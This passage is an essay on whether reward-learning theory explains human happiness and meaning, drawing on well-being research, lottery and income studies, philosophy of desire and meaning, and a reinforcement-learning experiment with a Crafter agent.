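Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied happiness from minute to minute. They gave 26 volunteers £20 each and had them make 150 choices, usually between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were. Their money grew to an average of £28.51, but their average happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance.

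Recent events predicted happiness much better than total earnings did. The equation that fitted best was

happiness = w₀ + Σ fᵏ (w₁C + w₂E + w₃δ)

The sum runs over all the choices so far, and k is how many choices ago each one was. C is the sure amount, if the person took it. If they gambled, E is the gamble's average payout and δ is the prediction error, the actual payout minus E. The forgetting factor f, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound from five choices ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of a pound received just now.

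All three weights were positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂. Suppose w₂ is 4 and w₃ is 8. A gamble that pays £2 or nothing has an average payout of £1, so winning adds 4 + 8 = 12 points of happiness and getting nothing adds 4 − 8 = −4. A gamble that costs either £2 or nothing has an average payout of −£1, so getting nothing, which lowered happiness in the first gamble, now raises it by −4 + 8 = 4 points.

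Low expectations make disappointment less likely, but they also lower happiness while people wait for the outcome. In a version of the game that hid the outcomes of half the gambles, choosing a promising gamble made people happier even if they never learned the result.

Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones for points. A 2021 replication of the study mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's replication database entry, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*.

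The players in these games knew the odds. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on races between two cars and learn from experience which one won more often. The screen showed the prize for each car, which changed at random. People considered both the prizes and the odds when they chose, but their happiness depended on whether they won and how likely they had thought they were to win. The size of the prize made little difference. Blain and Rutledge suggest that how people learn about the world may matter more for their feelings than the rewards they get.

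This counts against a simple version of Zaremba's claim, in which more reward always means more happiness. But the equation doesn't imply that people get used to everything. Someone who took a sure £1 every time would settle about 2.6w₁ above their baseline (w₁ × (1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + …)), and someone who took a sure 50p would settle half as far above it. The games involved small sums over a short time, so they can't show what years of reward do to a person.

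### Why people might get used to good things

Zaremba himself told Fridman that people quickly get used to whatever they have. You can own a very beautiful house, he said, but it stops bringing you joy unless you make an effort to appreciate it. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. In Gershman's *Subjective functions*, it happens because a goal stops motivating someone once they have reached it.

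Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why evolution would produce creatures that are so hard to satisfy. Like Singh and colleagues, they searched for the reward function that would make a simulated agent most successful. They built each candidate from three terms:

reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, such as 1 for reaching food. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action, so the second term rewards the agent for doing better than it expected. The third term compares r with an aspiration level, ρ, which the designer sets.

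The agent had 2,500 steps to find food in a grid of 49 squares, and could stay at the food once it found it. With only the first term, it collected an average of 1,322 units of objective reward. With only the third term and an aspiration level of 0.9, it collected 2,097. This second agent received a reward of −0.9 on every square without food, which pushed it to explore, as the smaller penalties did for Singh and colleagues' hungry agent.

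Discontent helped even more when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the agent with only the first term collected 840 units, the one with only comparison collected 2,669, and the one with both comparison and expectation collected 2,846. A smaller world with four squares in a row shows why. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets 1 per step from staying with the food learns to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets only 0.05 per step and values the square at 5. When the food disappears, the first agent keeps waiting because its estimate takes a long time to fall, while the second soon leaves.

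Dubey and colleagues treated the reward an agent gets at each moment as its happiness. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be happy on an empty square, where it would get 0.1 at every step, and would probably never find the food. The most successful agents were usually somewhat unhappy.

Unhappiness did not always help the agents. When they chose repeatedly among ten options with almost equal rewards, those that made comparisons did no better than those that didn't, but they were constantly dissatisfied. When the rewards kept changing, the most successful agent had an aspiration level that rose at every step, and it grew steadily less happy as it collected more objective reward.

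If human rewards work this way, someone could pursue them as well as possible and still not be satisfied, because the best available total might be low. However, calling these agents unhappy assumes that a reward of 0 feels neutral. In the simulations, 0 is the value an agent starts with for anything it hasn't tried. The results are good evidence that comparison can help a learner, but weaker evidence about how a life of comparison feels. Dubey and colleagues also set each agent's aspirations, whereas people may be able to change their own.

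### Lottery winners

The best-known evidence for hedonic adaptation comes from a small study that Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published in 1978. They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 non-winners from the same area, and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the non-winners rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than the non-winners in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

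The accident victims averaged 2.96, well below their neighbours, although people often cite the study as proof that neither luck nor disaster makes a lasting difference. The study also had only 22 winners, so it could easily have missed a real gain of half a point. Replication Index (2026) objects to the theory more generally because it can't explain why some people stay happy, such as couples who have enjoyed sharing their lives for 50 years.

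Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players in 2016, many of them more than a decade after the draw. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. Because chance decides who wins, differences between winners and other players are good evidence of the money's effect. The Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and that the effect hadn't faded after ten years. They were also slightly happier, but not by a statistically significant amount.

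Other lottery studies also found benefits. In *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, Oswald and Winkelmann found that German lottery winners became more satisfied with their income. In *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, Gardner and Oswald found that Britons who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 had better psychological health two years later than people who had won less or nothing.

Lottery winners' gains in life satisfaction are modest for the amount of money they win. In Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, an interview about the Swedish study, one of the researchers says that an unmarried person would have to win several million to become as happy as a married one. Marriage may not cause this difference, because happier people may be more likely to marry. The winners were much more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health, friends or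 family.

Ratings like these show how people judge their lives, but they don't measure how much reward a person has collected, because people decide for themselves what a 7 out of 10 means. A lottery winner who moves to a richer neighbourhood might begin to judge by higher standards and give the same rating to a better life. Higher standards would have hidden a gain in Sweden, so they can't explain the gain that researchers found there. But the winners may also have given higher ratings because they thought that someone with so much money ought to be satisfied. Lindqvist suspects that happiness answers reflect how people feel at the moment, while satisfaction answers depend more on whether people have what they think they can demand of life.

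### Is wealth a futile goal?

Researchers long disagreed about whether a high income makes daily life happier. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness stopped rising somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, based on yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021) used more than a million reports that Americans gave in real time and found no such limit. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so doubling an income from $50,000 to $100,000 went with about the same gain as doubling it from $100,000 to $200,000.

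The two sides then worked together on *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which found that happiness levels off as income rises only among the least happy 20 per cent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, this group's happiness stops rising at about $100,000, while the happiest people's happiness rises faster above that point. Killingsworth later compared a large American sample with two groups of extremely wealthy people, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that happiness kept rising even at that level of wealth.

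These are correlations, and happy people may earn more because they are happy. But together with the lottery results, they suggest that wealth does bring some satisfaction. For most people, satisfaction keeps rising with income, though each equal gain takes a larger increase in income than the last.

In 2014, Helga Dittmar, Tim Kasser and colleagues pooled results from 259 samples of people and found that those with more materialistic values tended to have lower well-being. The correlation was about −0.19 for the most widely used questionnaires, which ask, for example, whether people believe that possessions bring happiness and show success. It was only about −0.1 for measures of how much people cared about money alone. For life satisfaction in particular, the correlation was about −0.15, so materialism accounted statistically for only about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Materialism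 was more strongly linked to compulsive buying and a poor opinion of oneself.

Unhappy or insecure people may turn to money for comfort, which could produce the same correlations. Whether people get the money they want also seems to matter. In 2003, Carol Nickerson and colleagues reported on people who had started at selective American colleges in 1976. Those who had cared most about being well off financially were less satisfied with their lives about two decades later, but the gap was smaller among those with high household incomes.

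Zaremba's word "futile" is therefore too strong for wealth, though a life spent maximising it could still be a mistake. The lottery studies measure the effect of money that people didn't have to earn, so they can't show that earning as much as possible is worth the time. Many of the Swedes who won large prizes cut their working hours, which may be part of why they were more satisfied, but someone maximising wealth would keep working.

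### Wanting without liking

People can also be strongly driven to get something they don't enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the drive "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and has spent decades showing that different brain systems produce them. He measures liking by facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

In 1989, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine connections in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mice with unusually high dopamine. The mice ran more eagerly to a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but their faces showed no more enjoyment when they tasted it. Dopamine by itself seems to do little for people's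 mood, too. Rutledge and colleagues cite a study in which a drug that raises dopamine did not improve healthy volunteers' mood.

The most extreme case so far is probably an experiment that Shelley Warlow, Berridge and colleagues published in 2020. They gave rats a metal rod that shocked them when they touched it, and used light to activate certain neurons in the amygdala whenever the rats were near the rod. The rats kept going back to touch it, though nothing suggests that they had come to enjoy the shocks.

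Reinforcement learning theory doesn't require an agent to enjoy its rewards. If "reward function" means whatever makes people want things, some people could optimise it and be miserable, as in addiction, where craving can grow while pleasure fades. If it means what people like, getting more of it is more likely to make them happy, but it no longer explains everything they do. Zaremba's claim requires a single function that both explains what people do and makes them happy when they optimise it. For everyday rewards such as food and company, wanting and liking usually go together, so his claim is a reasonable rule of thumb.

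### Satisfied lives and meaningful lives

A life full of things someone likes may still not seem meaningful to them. In 2013, Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs, Jennifer Aaker and Emily Garbinsky published a survey of 397 American adults, who rated how happy and how meaningful their lives were and answered many other questions. The two ratings were closely correlated, at between 0.6 and 0.7. After removing what the ratings had in common, the researchers found that good health, an easy life and enough money to buy what one wanted were associated with happiness but had little to do with meaning. Stress, worry and giving to others were associated with more meaning and less happiness.

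Removing the overlap between happiness and meaning can make the difference between them look bigger than it is. Suppose stress has a correlation of −0.2 with happiness and 0 with meaning, and happiness and meaning have a correlation of 0.7. After adjusting for happiness, the correlation between stress and meaning becomes +0.2, even though stressed people don't find their lives more meaningful than other people do. This happens because the adjustment compares people who are equally happy, and a stressed person who is as happy as a relaxed one probably has something that makes up for the stress, possibly a sense of meaning.

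Some psychologists doubt that there is much difference between well-being as pleasure and satisfaction and well-being as living a full and worthwhile life. In 2016, David Disabato, Todd Kashdan and colleagues analysed answers from 7,617 people in 109 countries and estimated a correlation of 0.96 between the two. If that estimate is right, researchers can hardly distinguish them with questionnaires.

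Comparisons between countries, which don't depend on Baumeister's adjustment, suggest that life satisfaction and meaning can differ. In a 2014 study of poll data from 132 countries, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives on average, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion seemed to explain much of the difference in meaning. In 2022, Rhia Catapano, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues found in data from more than 500,000 people that a sense of meaning predicted happiness less well among people with high incomes than among people with low incomes. These results support Baumeister's finding that money is more closely connected with happiness than with meaning, even if his survey exaggerated the contrast.

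Effort may be another difference. Models of choice usually count effort against an option, so a person who wants the most reward should avoid any effort that doesn't lead to more of something else. But people climb mountains and run marathons, and in 2025 Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Michael Inzlicht published experiments in which people rated tasks as more meaningful when they had to work harder at them. If the pianist could learn her new piece overnight by taking a pill, she might be just as pleased with her playing but find it less meaningful.

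A defender of the reward view could say that effort has become a learned reward, because hard work has often come before success. Or people may persuade themselves that a task was worthwhile so that they don't have to admit they wasted their energy. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some students go through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group. The discussion was extremely dull, but those students rated it more highly than students who had got in easily did. So when people rate hard tasks as more meaningful, we can't tell from the ratings whether the effort made the tasks more worth doing.

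## Would knowing the function reveal what makes the life meaningful?

People's ratings show how meaningful they find their lives, but perhaps they can be wrong about that. Suppose researchers solved every problem of measurement and wrote down the complete reward function of the daughter who nurses her father. To learn from it what makes her life meaningful, they would need an argument like this:

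1. A person's reward function determines what they ultimately desire.
2. A life is meaningful to the extent that it satisfies the person's desires.
3. A person's reward function therefore determines what makes their life meaningful.

Zaremba stated only the conclusion. Philosophers have defended both premises, though seldom together.

### From reward to desire

In reinforcement learning, a reward is something that drives learning, so the first premise needs a theory that connects learning with desire. The premise would look obvious if "reward" just meant whatever people want.

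The usual theory of desire holds that wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it, so he doesn't seem to want the radios to be on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a similar case, in which a tennis player believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault and, made nervous by this belief, hits that very serve.

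In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder proposed finding out what desire is the way chemists found out what water is. He looked for the brain system that produces desire's usual effects, such as action and pleasure, and concluded that it was the dopamine system, whose essential job is to drive learning. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats their example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. The smile worked as a reward, so Juan wanted it, probably because he wants his partner's approval.

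If this theory is correct, the first premise is true almost by definition. But the theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without being able to act or feel anything, as long as it could represent the weather and learn from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to swallow. Defenders can reply that a scientific account of desire may leave out the features we usually associate with it. But it is difficult to see how sunny days could make such a creature's life meaningful, so defending the first premise this way makes the second less plausible.

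Pober objects to Arpaly and Schroeder's theory for a different reason. Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but it is far too sweet. The theory implies that Marge had wanted frog legs all along, or at least something that tastes like them, and that Homer hadn't wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Most people would say the opposite. A desire also has to motivate someone before they get what they want, whereas the brain registers the reward only when they get it. Pober therefore identifies desires with the rewards that the brain expects.

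In reinforcement learning terms, Pober's version ties desire to learned value, so someone who knew only a person's reward function wouldn't know what that person desires. Ana's reward function favours caring for people, but she has never tried it and doesn't want to. Arpaly and Schroeder reject this version because an expectation, unlike a desire, can be false. Their own theory also seems to fit better with the second premise. They describe addiction as making the brain expect more reward from a drug than the drug delivers, without increasing the desire itself. Few people would say that satisfying such an inflated craving makes a life more meaningful.

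A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions what Schroeder counts as an ultimate desire. He reserves the term for desires that last, which excludes hunger because it comes and goes. On his account, a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll wants it only as a means of keeping blood sugar and similar quantities near their set points, which the child wants for its own sake. The reviewer finds this implausible. If Schroeder is right, a list of ultimate desires would also be a poor place to look for the meaning of life, since it would include the right level of salt in the blood. Another difficulty is that people pursue some goals without feeling any desire for them, and *Pleasure and Desire* warns that many philosophers confuse having a goal with feeling a desire. The daughter might keep a promise to her father on a day when nothing about it appeals to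 her.

### Sisyphus gets his wish

Even if a reward function revealed everything a person desires, satisfying those desires might not make the person's life meaningful. The best-known test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, only for it to roll back down each time. Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, argues that this existence is meaningless because nothing ever comes of the work. The effort and pain are not the reason, since rolling a pebble would be just as pointless. The work would have a point if Sisyphus rolled up many stones and they stayed at the top as part of a beautiful, lasting temple.

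Taylor then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that gives him an insatiable desire to roll stones. In effect, they rewrite his reward function to fit his punishment. At first Taylor insists that this adds no meaning, because the stones still roll back. But he then argues that if Sisyphus finished the temple, he would have an eternity to admire it and nothing left to do, which Taylor calls infinite boredom. Human achievements don't last either. Taylor describes a ruined farmhouse where a family once made plans and raised children. He thinks its builders didn't need it to last forever, because building it was what they wanted to do. Migrating birds, too, would gain nothing from a cage full of food that saved them the journey. Taylor concludes that meaning comes from within, from having the will to do what one is doing.

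Taylor's conclusion is a form of subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes make their life meaningful. It supports something close to the second premise, but for Taylor the pursuit matters more than the result, since Sisyphus's desire is never satisfied for more than a moment.

Wolf (2007) replies in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that the substance makes the task less boring but just as futile. Sisyphus's experience is now as good as it can be, yet many people wouldn't envy him, so his life must lack something other than good experience. She even suspects he is worse off than before. She can imagine only two ways he could come to find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either he sees something in it that isn't there, or he has become too dull to notice how pointless it is.

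Wolf holds a hybrid view, in which meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". An objectivist, by contrast, would say that facts independent of Sisyphus's attitudes make his life meaningful or meaningless. If his stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village, but he neither knows nor cares about the village, Wolf sees no reason to call his life more meaningful. She also thinks a person has to act on what they love, because admiring it from a distance isn't enough. Her example is staying up all night to sew wings on her daughter's butterfly costume, which she does neither for her own good nor out of duty. She contrasts this with a woman whose world revolves around a goldfish and a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand.

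On the hybrid view, a reward function could supply at most half of the answer. It might reveal whether the daughter nurses her father out of love or fear of gossip. This matters to Wolf because people who do valuable work without caring about it may reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning. But the function wouldn't reveal whether a frail father is more worth loving than a goldfish.

### Who decides what is worth loving?

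Subjectivists can answer that Wolf has overlooked the possibility Taylor described. The gods changed what Sisyphus wants, and he can want to roll stones while knowing that they will roll back, just as mountaineers want to climb while knowing that they will have to come down. This is a good reply to the charge that he must be deluded or stupid, though it doesn't show that his life has everything we would want in our own.

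Reward functions can also explain why readers feel sorry for Sisyphus. For the painter who was offered a pill, life after taking it scored lower by her old reward function than by her new one. Similarly, most readers have reward functions that give nothing for rolling stones, so they give Sisyphus's life a low score. But all of people's judgements about what is worth doing, including any correct ones, may be connected with what rewards them, so this explanation can't show that Wolf is wrong.

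A more practical complaint is that Wolf needs a way to tell which things are worth loving. *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* (2016) points out that this is hard, and adds that Albert Camus, whom Wolf cites on Sisyphus, wanted readers to imagine Sisyphus happy. Wolf counts basketball as worthwhile and sudoku as worthless, and the difference isn't obvious. In her published lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2010), she answers that we can find the question intelligible while being humble about our ability to answer it. That seems right, since people argued sensibly about which diseases were infectious long before they had a reliable test.

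Arpaly, who co-authored the reward theory of desire, defended a subjectivist view in a comment in the same book. She thought that hardly any adult could be fulfilled by looking after a goldfish, so we suspect something has gone wrong when someone says they are. But if a child with a severe intellectual disability really were fulfilled by it, she thought, it would make that child's life more meaningful. Her view agrees with Wolf's in most real cases without appealing to objective value, because human reward functions are fairly similar. It therefore helps little with the case of Sisyphus, whose reward function is deliberately inhuman.

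The poet and philosopher John Koethe, another commentator in Wolf's book, accepts the hybrid view but argues that it can be uncomfortable for ambitious artists, who can't tell from the inside whether they have succeeded or are deluded, because their devotion could feel the same either way. The French writer Raymond Roussel, for example, ranked himself with Dante and Shakespeare, and told his psychiatrist that he kept his curtains shut while writing because the light from his pen might harm people outside. He is still little known, though his admirers have included Marcel Duchamp and Michel Foucault. Successful and deluded artists could also have the same reward function, so if Koethe and Wolf are right, a complete description of Roussel's would not show whether he had spent his life well or wasted it.

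Harry Frankfurt tried to remove the problem by reversing the relation between love and worth. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argued that we don't necessarily love things because we see value in them, and that whatever we love becomes valuable to us because we love it. He said he had loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing about their merits. Wolf uses his phrase "reasons of love", but notes that he firmly rejects her requirement that the object of love be worthy.

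If love creates worth, someone who knew what the daughter loves would know what has worth for her. But love in Frankfurt's sense is much narrower than desire. It is a concern for something for its own sake, which the person can't stop at will and wholeheartedly accepts. An addict who hates his craving gets plenty of reward from the drug but doesn't love it. To find out what he loves, we would have to know which of his desires he wholeheartedly accepts, and a table of rewards doesn't include that.

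Children are also an easy case, because nearly everyone already thinks they are worth loving. Koethe gives a harder example: someone who devotes their life to assembling the world's largest ball of string. Frankfurt can rightly say that the string has become important to this person, but it is less clear that this makes it worth devoting a life to.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you wouldn't know you were there. It would feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things, be a certain sort of person and be in contact with reality.

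The example shows that "satisfying a desire" can mean either getting the reward or having the desire come true. The reward system responds to what a person perceives and believes, so a convincing illusion of a smile would reward Juan as much as a real one. But Juan wants his partner to smile, and inside the machine he would get the reward while that desire remained unfulfilled. Someone who chose their life by its total reward should plug in, while someone who wanted their desires to come true should usually stay out. A subjectivist can therefore accept Nozick's conclusion and still hold that meaning depends on desires, as long as those desires are about the world.

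Surveys suggest that people's reluctance to plug in has more than one cause. In 2014, Dan Weijers reported that 84 per cent of the people he asked would refuse. But in 2010, Felipe De Brigard had asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent wanted to stay. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent did. Even when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only half chose to leave.

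If people cared mainly about contact with reality, many more should have left. De Brigard attributes this to a preference for whatever life people already have. This weakens Nozick's argument considerably, but it doesn't show that people care only about experience. Someone who leaves the machine loses all the friends they thought they had, and a person who cared only about pleasure might expect to enjoy Monaco. Also, the surveys asked people which life they would choose, not which would be more meaningful. A person could sensibly prefer a pleasant illusion to prison and still think the illusion would be less meaningful, just as people can be satisfied with lives they don't find very meaningful.

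### Stepping back

Thomas Nagel's "The Absurd" (1971) raises a problem for any proposed source of meaning. People often say that life is absurd because nothing we do will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that if so, it doesn't matter now that it won't matter then. People also say that life is absurd because we do each activity for the sake of another, with no final purpose. Nagel replies that reasons often end within life. Nobody needs a further justification for taking an aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove.

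According to Nagel, life is absurd because people take their lives seriously but can also step back and see everything they are serious about as arbitrary. The daughter works hard to make her father comfortable, and she can ask why comfort matters. If someone tells her that it serves a larger purpose, such as the progress of humanity or the glory of God, she can ask why that matters too.

Knowing her reward function wouldn't protect her from this. She might wonder why the number beside her father's name isn't lower. Her genes, the growth of her brain and her experience would explain why she cares, but they wouldn't give her a reason to care. A printed list of rewards might even make stepping back easier, because it would show her all her concerns at once, as a stranger might see them.

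Yet being able to doubt something doesn't make it worthless. Nagel thinks that people who have stepped back from their lives go on living as before, but with some irony. He adds that if nothing matters, then the absurdity doesn't matter either, so we don't need Camus's heroic defiance. A mouse's life isn't absurd, because a mouse can't step back from it, but few people would want to be a mouse to escape absurdity.

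Wolf draws a more constructive lesson from the same exercise. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, she thinks that a life devoted only to one's own fulfilment looks silly once we recognise how small our place in the universe is, because such a life treats one's own happiness as all that matters. The remedy is to care about something whose value doesn't depend on oneself. Nagel would say that we can step back from that as well, but Wolf's point requires only that each of us is one person among many, which is hard to doubt however far we step back.

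### What are people for?

Engineers write reward functions for a purpose, so someone who found an abandoned robot could learn a good deal about what it was for by reading its code. A human reward function might similarly be a clue to what people are for. That purpose would then be the standard for a meaningful life, and there would be no need to decide which desires are worth satisfying.

Aristotle's version, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, doesn't require a designer. He observed that a flute player, a carpenter, an eye and a hand each have a characteristic function, and that each is good when it performs that function well. He thought it would be strange if a human being had none. He argued that the human function can't be merely living, which plants do too, or perceiving, which other animals also do. That leaves activity guided by reason, so he concluded that a good human life is one spent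 doing this well over a complete lifetime.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, eyes and hands serve a larger whole, but it doesn't follow that the whole person serves a purpose. Second, an ability isn't valuable just because only humans have it. Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that lighting fires, ruining the environment and killing things for fun also distinguish humans from other animals.

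Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) avoids the second problem by asking what members of a species need to live well. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't help with the hunt is defective too. Human beings depend on one another's promises and help, so someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits them is defective in the same sense. Foot adds that human good goes beyond survival and reproduction, so a person who chooses to remain childless isn't defective for that reason.

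On Foot's view, a reward function is one more thing that can be healthy or faulty. Someone who finds cruelty rewarding has a defect, however much reward they collect. This is an advantage over simple subjectivism. But a standard for the whole species doesn't settle whether Ana should be a builder or a carer, because human communities need both. It also leaves Nagel's question open, since the wolf that skips the hunt might be doing very well for itself and, if it could talk, might ask why it should care about being a good specimen.

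Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people had no function of this kind to find. In a 1945 lecture, he compared human beings with a paper-knife. A craftsman who makes one already knows what it is for, so its purpose exists before it does. Sartre believed that no God had conceived of humanity this way, and concluded that people first exist and then make themselves what they are. The comparison works well for a machine with a programmed reward, but less well for Sartre's stronger claim about people, because someone can be born with strong inclinations, such as hunger, even if nobody intended them.

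Kurt Baier argued that people should be glad not to have been made for a purpose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life, meaning of* lists his 1957 inaugural lecture in Canberra as a defence of the view that life can have meaning without religion. Baier distinguished the purposes people have when they act from the purpose a tool was made to serve. Asking a uniformed servant at a garden party what he is for would insult him by treating him as a gadget. Science may lead us to give up the idea that we have a purpose of this second kind, but people would still have their own purposes.

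An assigned purpose might also be one that nobody would want. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick imagined that the role of human beings in the cosmos was to provide food for passing space travellers. Learning this wouldn't make anyone's life more meaningful, even if the travellers were important. Serving a purpose could give our lives meaning only if the purpose were good and we could accept it as our own. These are the two conditions in Wolf's hybrid view, so the fact that a designer assigned the purpose adds very little meaning. Similarly, a daughter whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm still has to decide whether farming is worth doing and whether she cares about it.

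### Could evolution assign a purpose?

Evolution is the closest thing to a designer that science offers. Biologists say the heart is for pumping blood, and many philosophers explain this by the heart's history, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Evolution can give the reward system a function in the same sense. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent how good or bad things are for an animal's survival and reproduction, because that is what they reliably carry information about.

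But that gives a function to a part of the person. No similar history shows that the whole person is for spreading genes, any more than a whole tree is for growing leaves. And if Carruthers is right, a strong feeling of attraction is evidence that something tended to be good for our ancestors' descendants, but that doesn't make it worth devoting a life to. The mind may constantly rank things as better or worse, as Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind*, but she means better or worse relative to some goal, which may be survival or just a cup of coffee. Such rankings don't settle whether the goal itself is good.

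Ilya Sutskever gave a similar answer a year before Zaremba's interview. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him what objective function was implicit in human existence and what the meaning of life was. Sutskever said he thought the question was "wrong in some way" because it implies that there is an external answer. We exist, he said, which is amazing, and we should try to make the most of it. Fridman suggested that the objective function was just hard to state. Sutskever said he was making a different point, that people want things and "our wants are our objective functions". People can also decide later that what they wanted before is no longer good.

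He guessed that evolution probably does have an objective, to survive, procreate and ensure one's children succeed, but said that this doesn't answer the question about meaning. Earlier in the conversation, he had doubted that it was useful to describe evolution as minimising a cost function, the quantity that training a neural network reduces. He compared evolution with the economy, which tends in certain directions without a single target. The two remarks don't fit together perfectly, but his conclusion holds either way. If evolution has no objective, it can't give us one, and if it has one, we can still ask whether to adopt it.

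Sutskever therefore accepts something like the first premise, that people have objective functions and these are their wants, but he doesn't treat any of them as the meaning of life. His advice to enjoy more and suffer less is closest to subjectivism. It doesn't explain how people can discover that something they wanted was no longer good, which sounds more like correcting a mistake than a change of taste.

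### A game with nothing left to do

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) describes an agent whose expected reward runs out, and compares this with a person's loss of meaning. Naderi, Akherati and Chen trained the agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and finally mining a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each achievement and nothing for repeating it. It also gets 0.1 whenever its health rises by a point and −0.1 whenever its health falls by a point.

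The agent's value function predicts a lot of future reward at the start of a game, but the prediction falls quickly as the agent completes achievements. In the game the paper follows in detail, it was close to zero by about step 300, when the agent had almost everything except the diamond. It rose again briefly when the agent found a diamond at step 610. The agent has no memory of what it has done, so it seems to judge its progress by what it is carrying. The prediction fell when the researchers gave the agent the possessions from late in a game and changed nothing else, and it rose when they did the reverse. Both happened in 89 per cent of the games they tested.

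The agent then ended 69 per cent of 10,000 games by walking into lava. It received no penalty for dying this way, whereas staying alive could bring a small net loss of reward. With its discount factor of 0.99, losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later would add up to −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Naderi and colleagues call situations with a negative predicted value "depressed states". They compare the agent with successful people who become depressed after getting everything they wanted, and suggest that more humanlike agents will need a deeper meaning in their existence.

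The experiment does show that if nearly all of the reward comes from things that count only once, a good learner will eventually have little to look forward to. Taylor's Sisyphus would be in the same position after finishing his temple, and the wish to roll stones saves him because it never runs out. People whose rewards came mostly from a list of ambitions might well feel empty after achieving them all. But human reward functions aren't generally like that. Food is rewarding again the next day, and if Gershman is right, people who have reached a goal soon choose another.

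But the agent usually hadn't done everything. It collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of the games, and 64 per cent of the games without a diamond ended in lava too. The agent was nearly always low on food, water or energy just before it entered the lava, so it may have been avoiding the upcoming penalties. Some of these deaths may also have been accidents, because the game puts both diamonds and lava in its mountains, and an agent that loses nothing by dying has little reason to be careful.

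The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty of 2 for dying, after which the agent stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest achievements. The penalty gave it a reason to stay alive without adding anything to achieve. A reward of 0.01 for every step survived might also have worked, since with this discount factor it would add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 over a long life. But nobody would say that such a reward had given the agent's life meaning.

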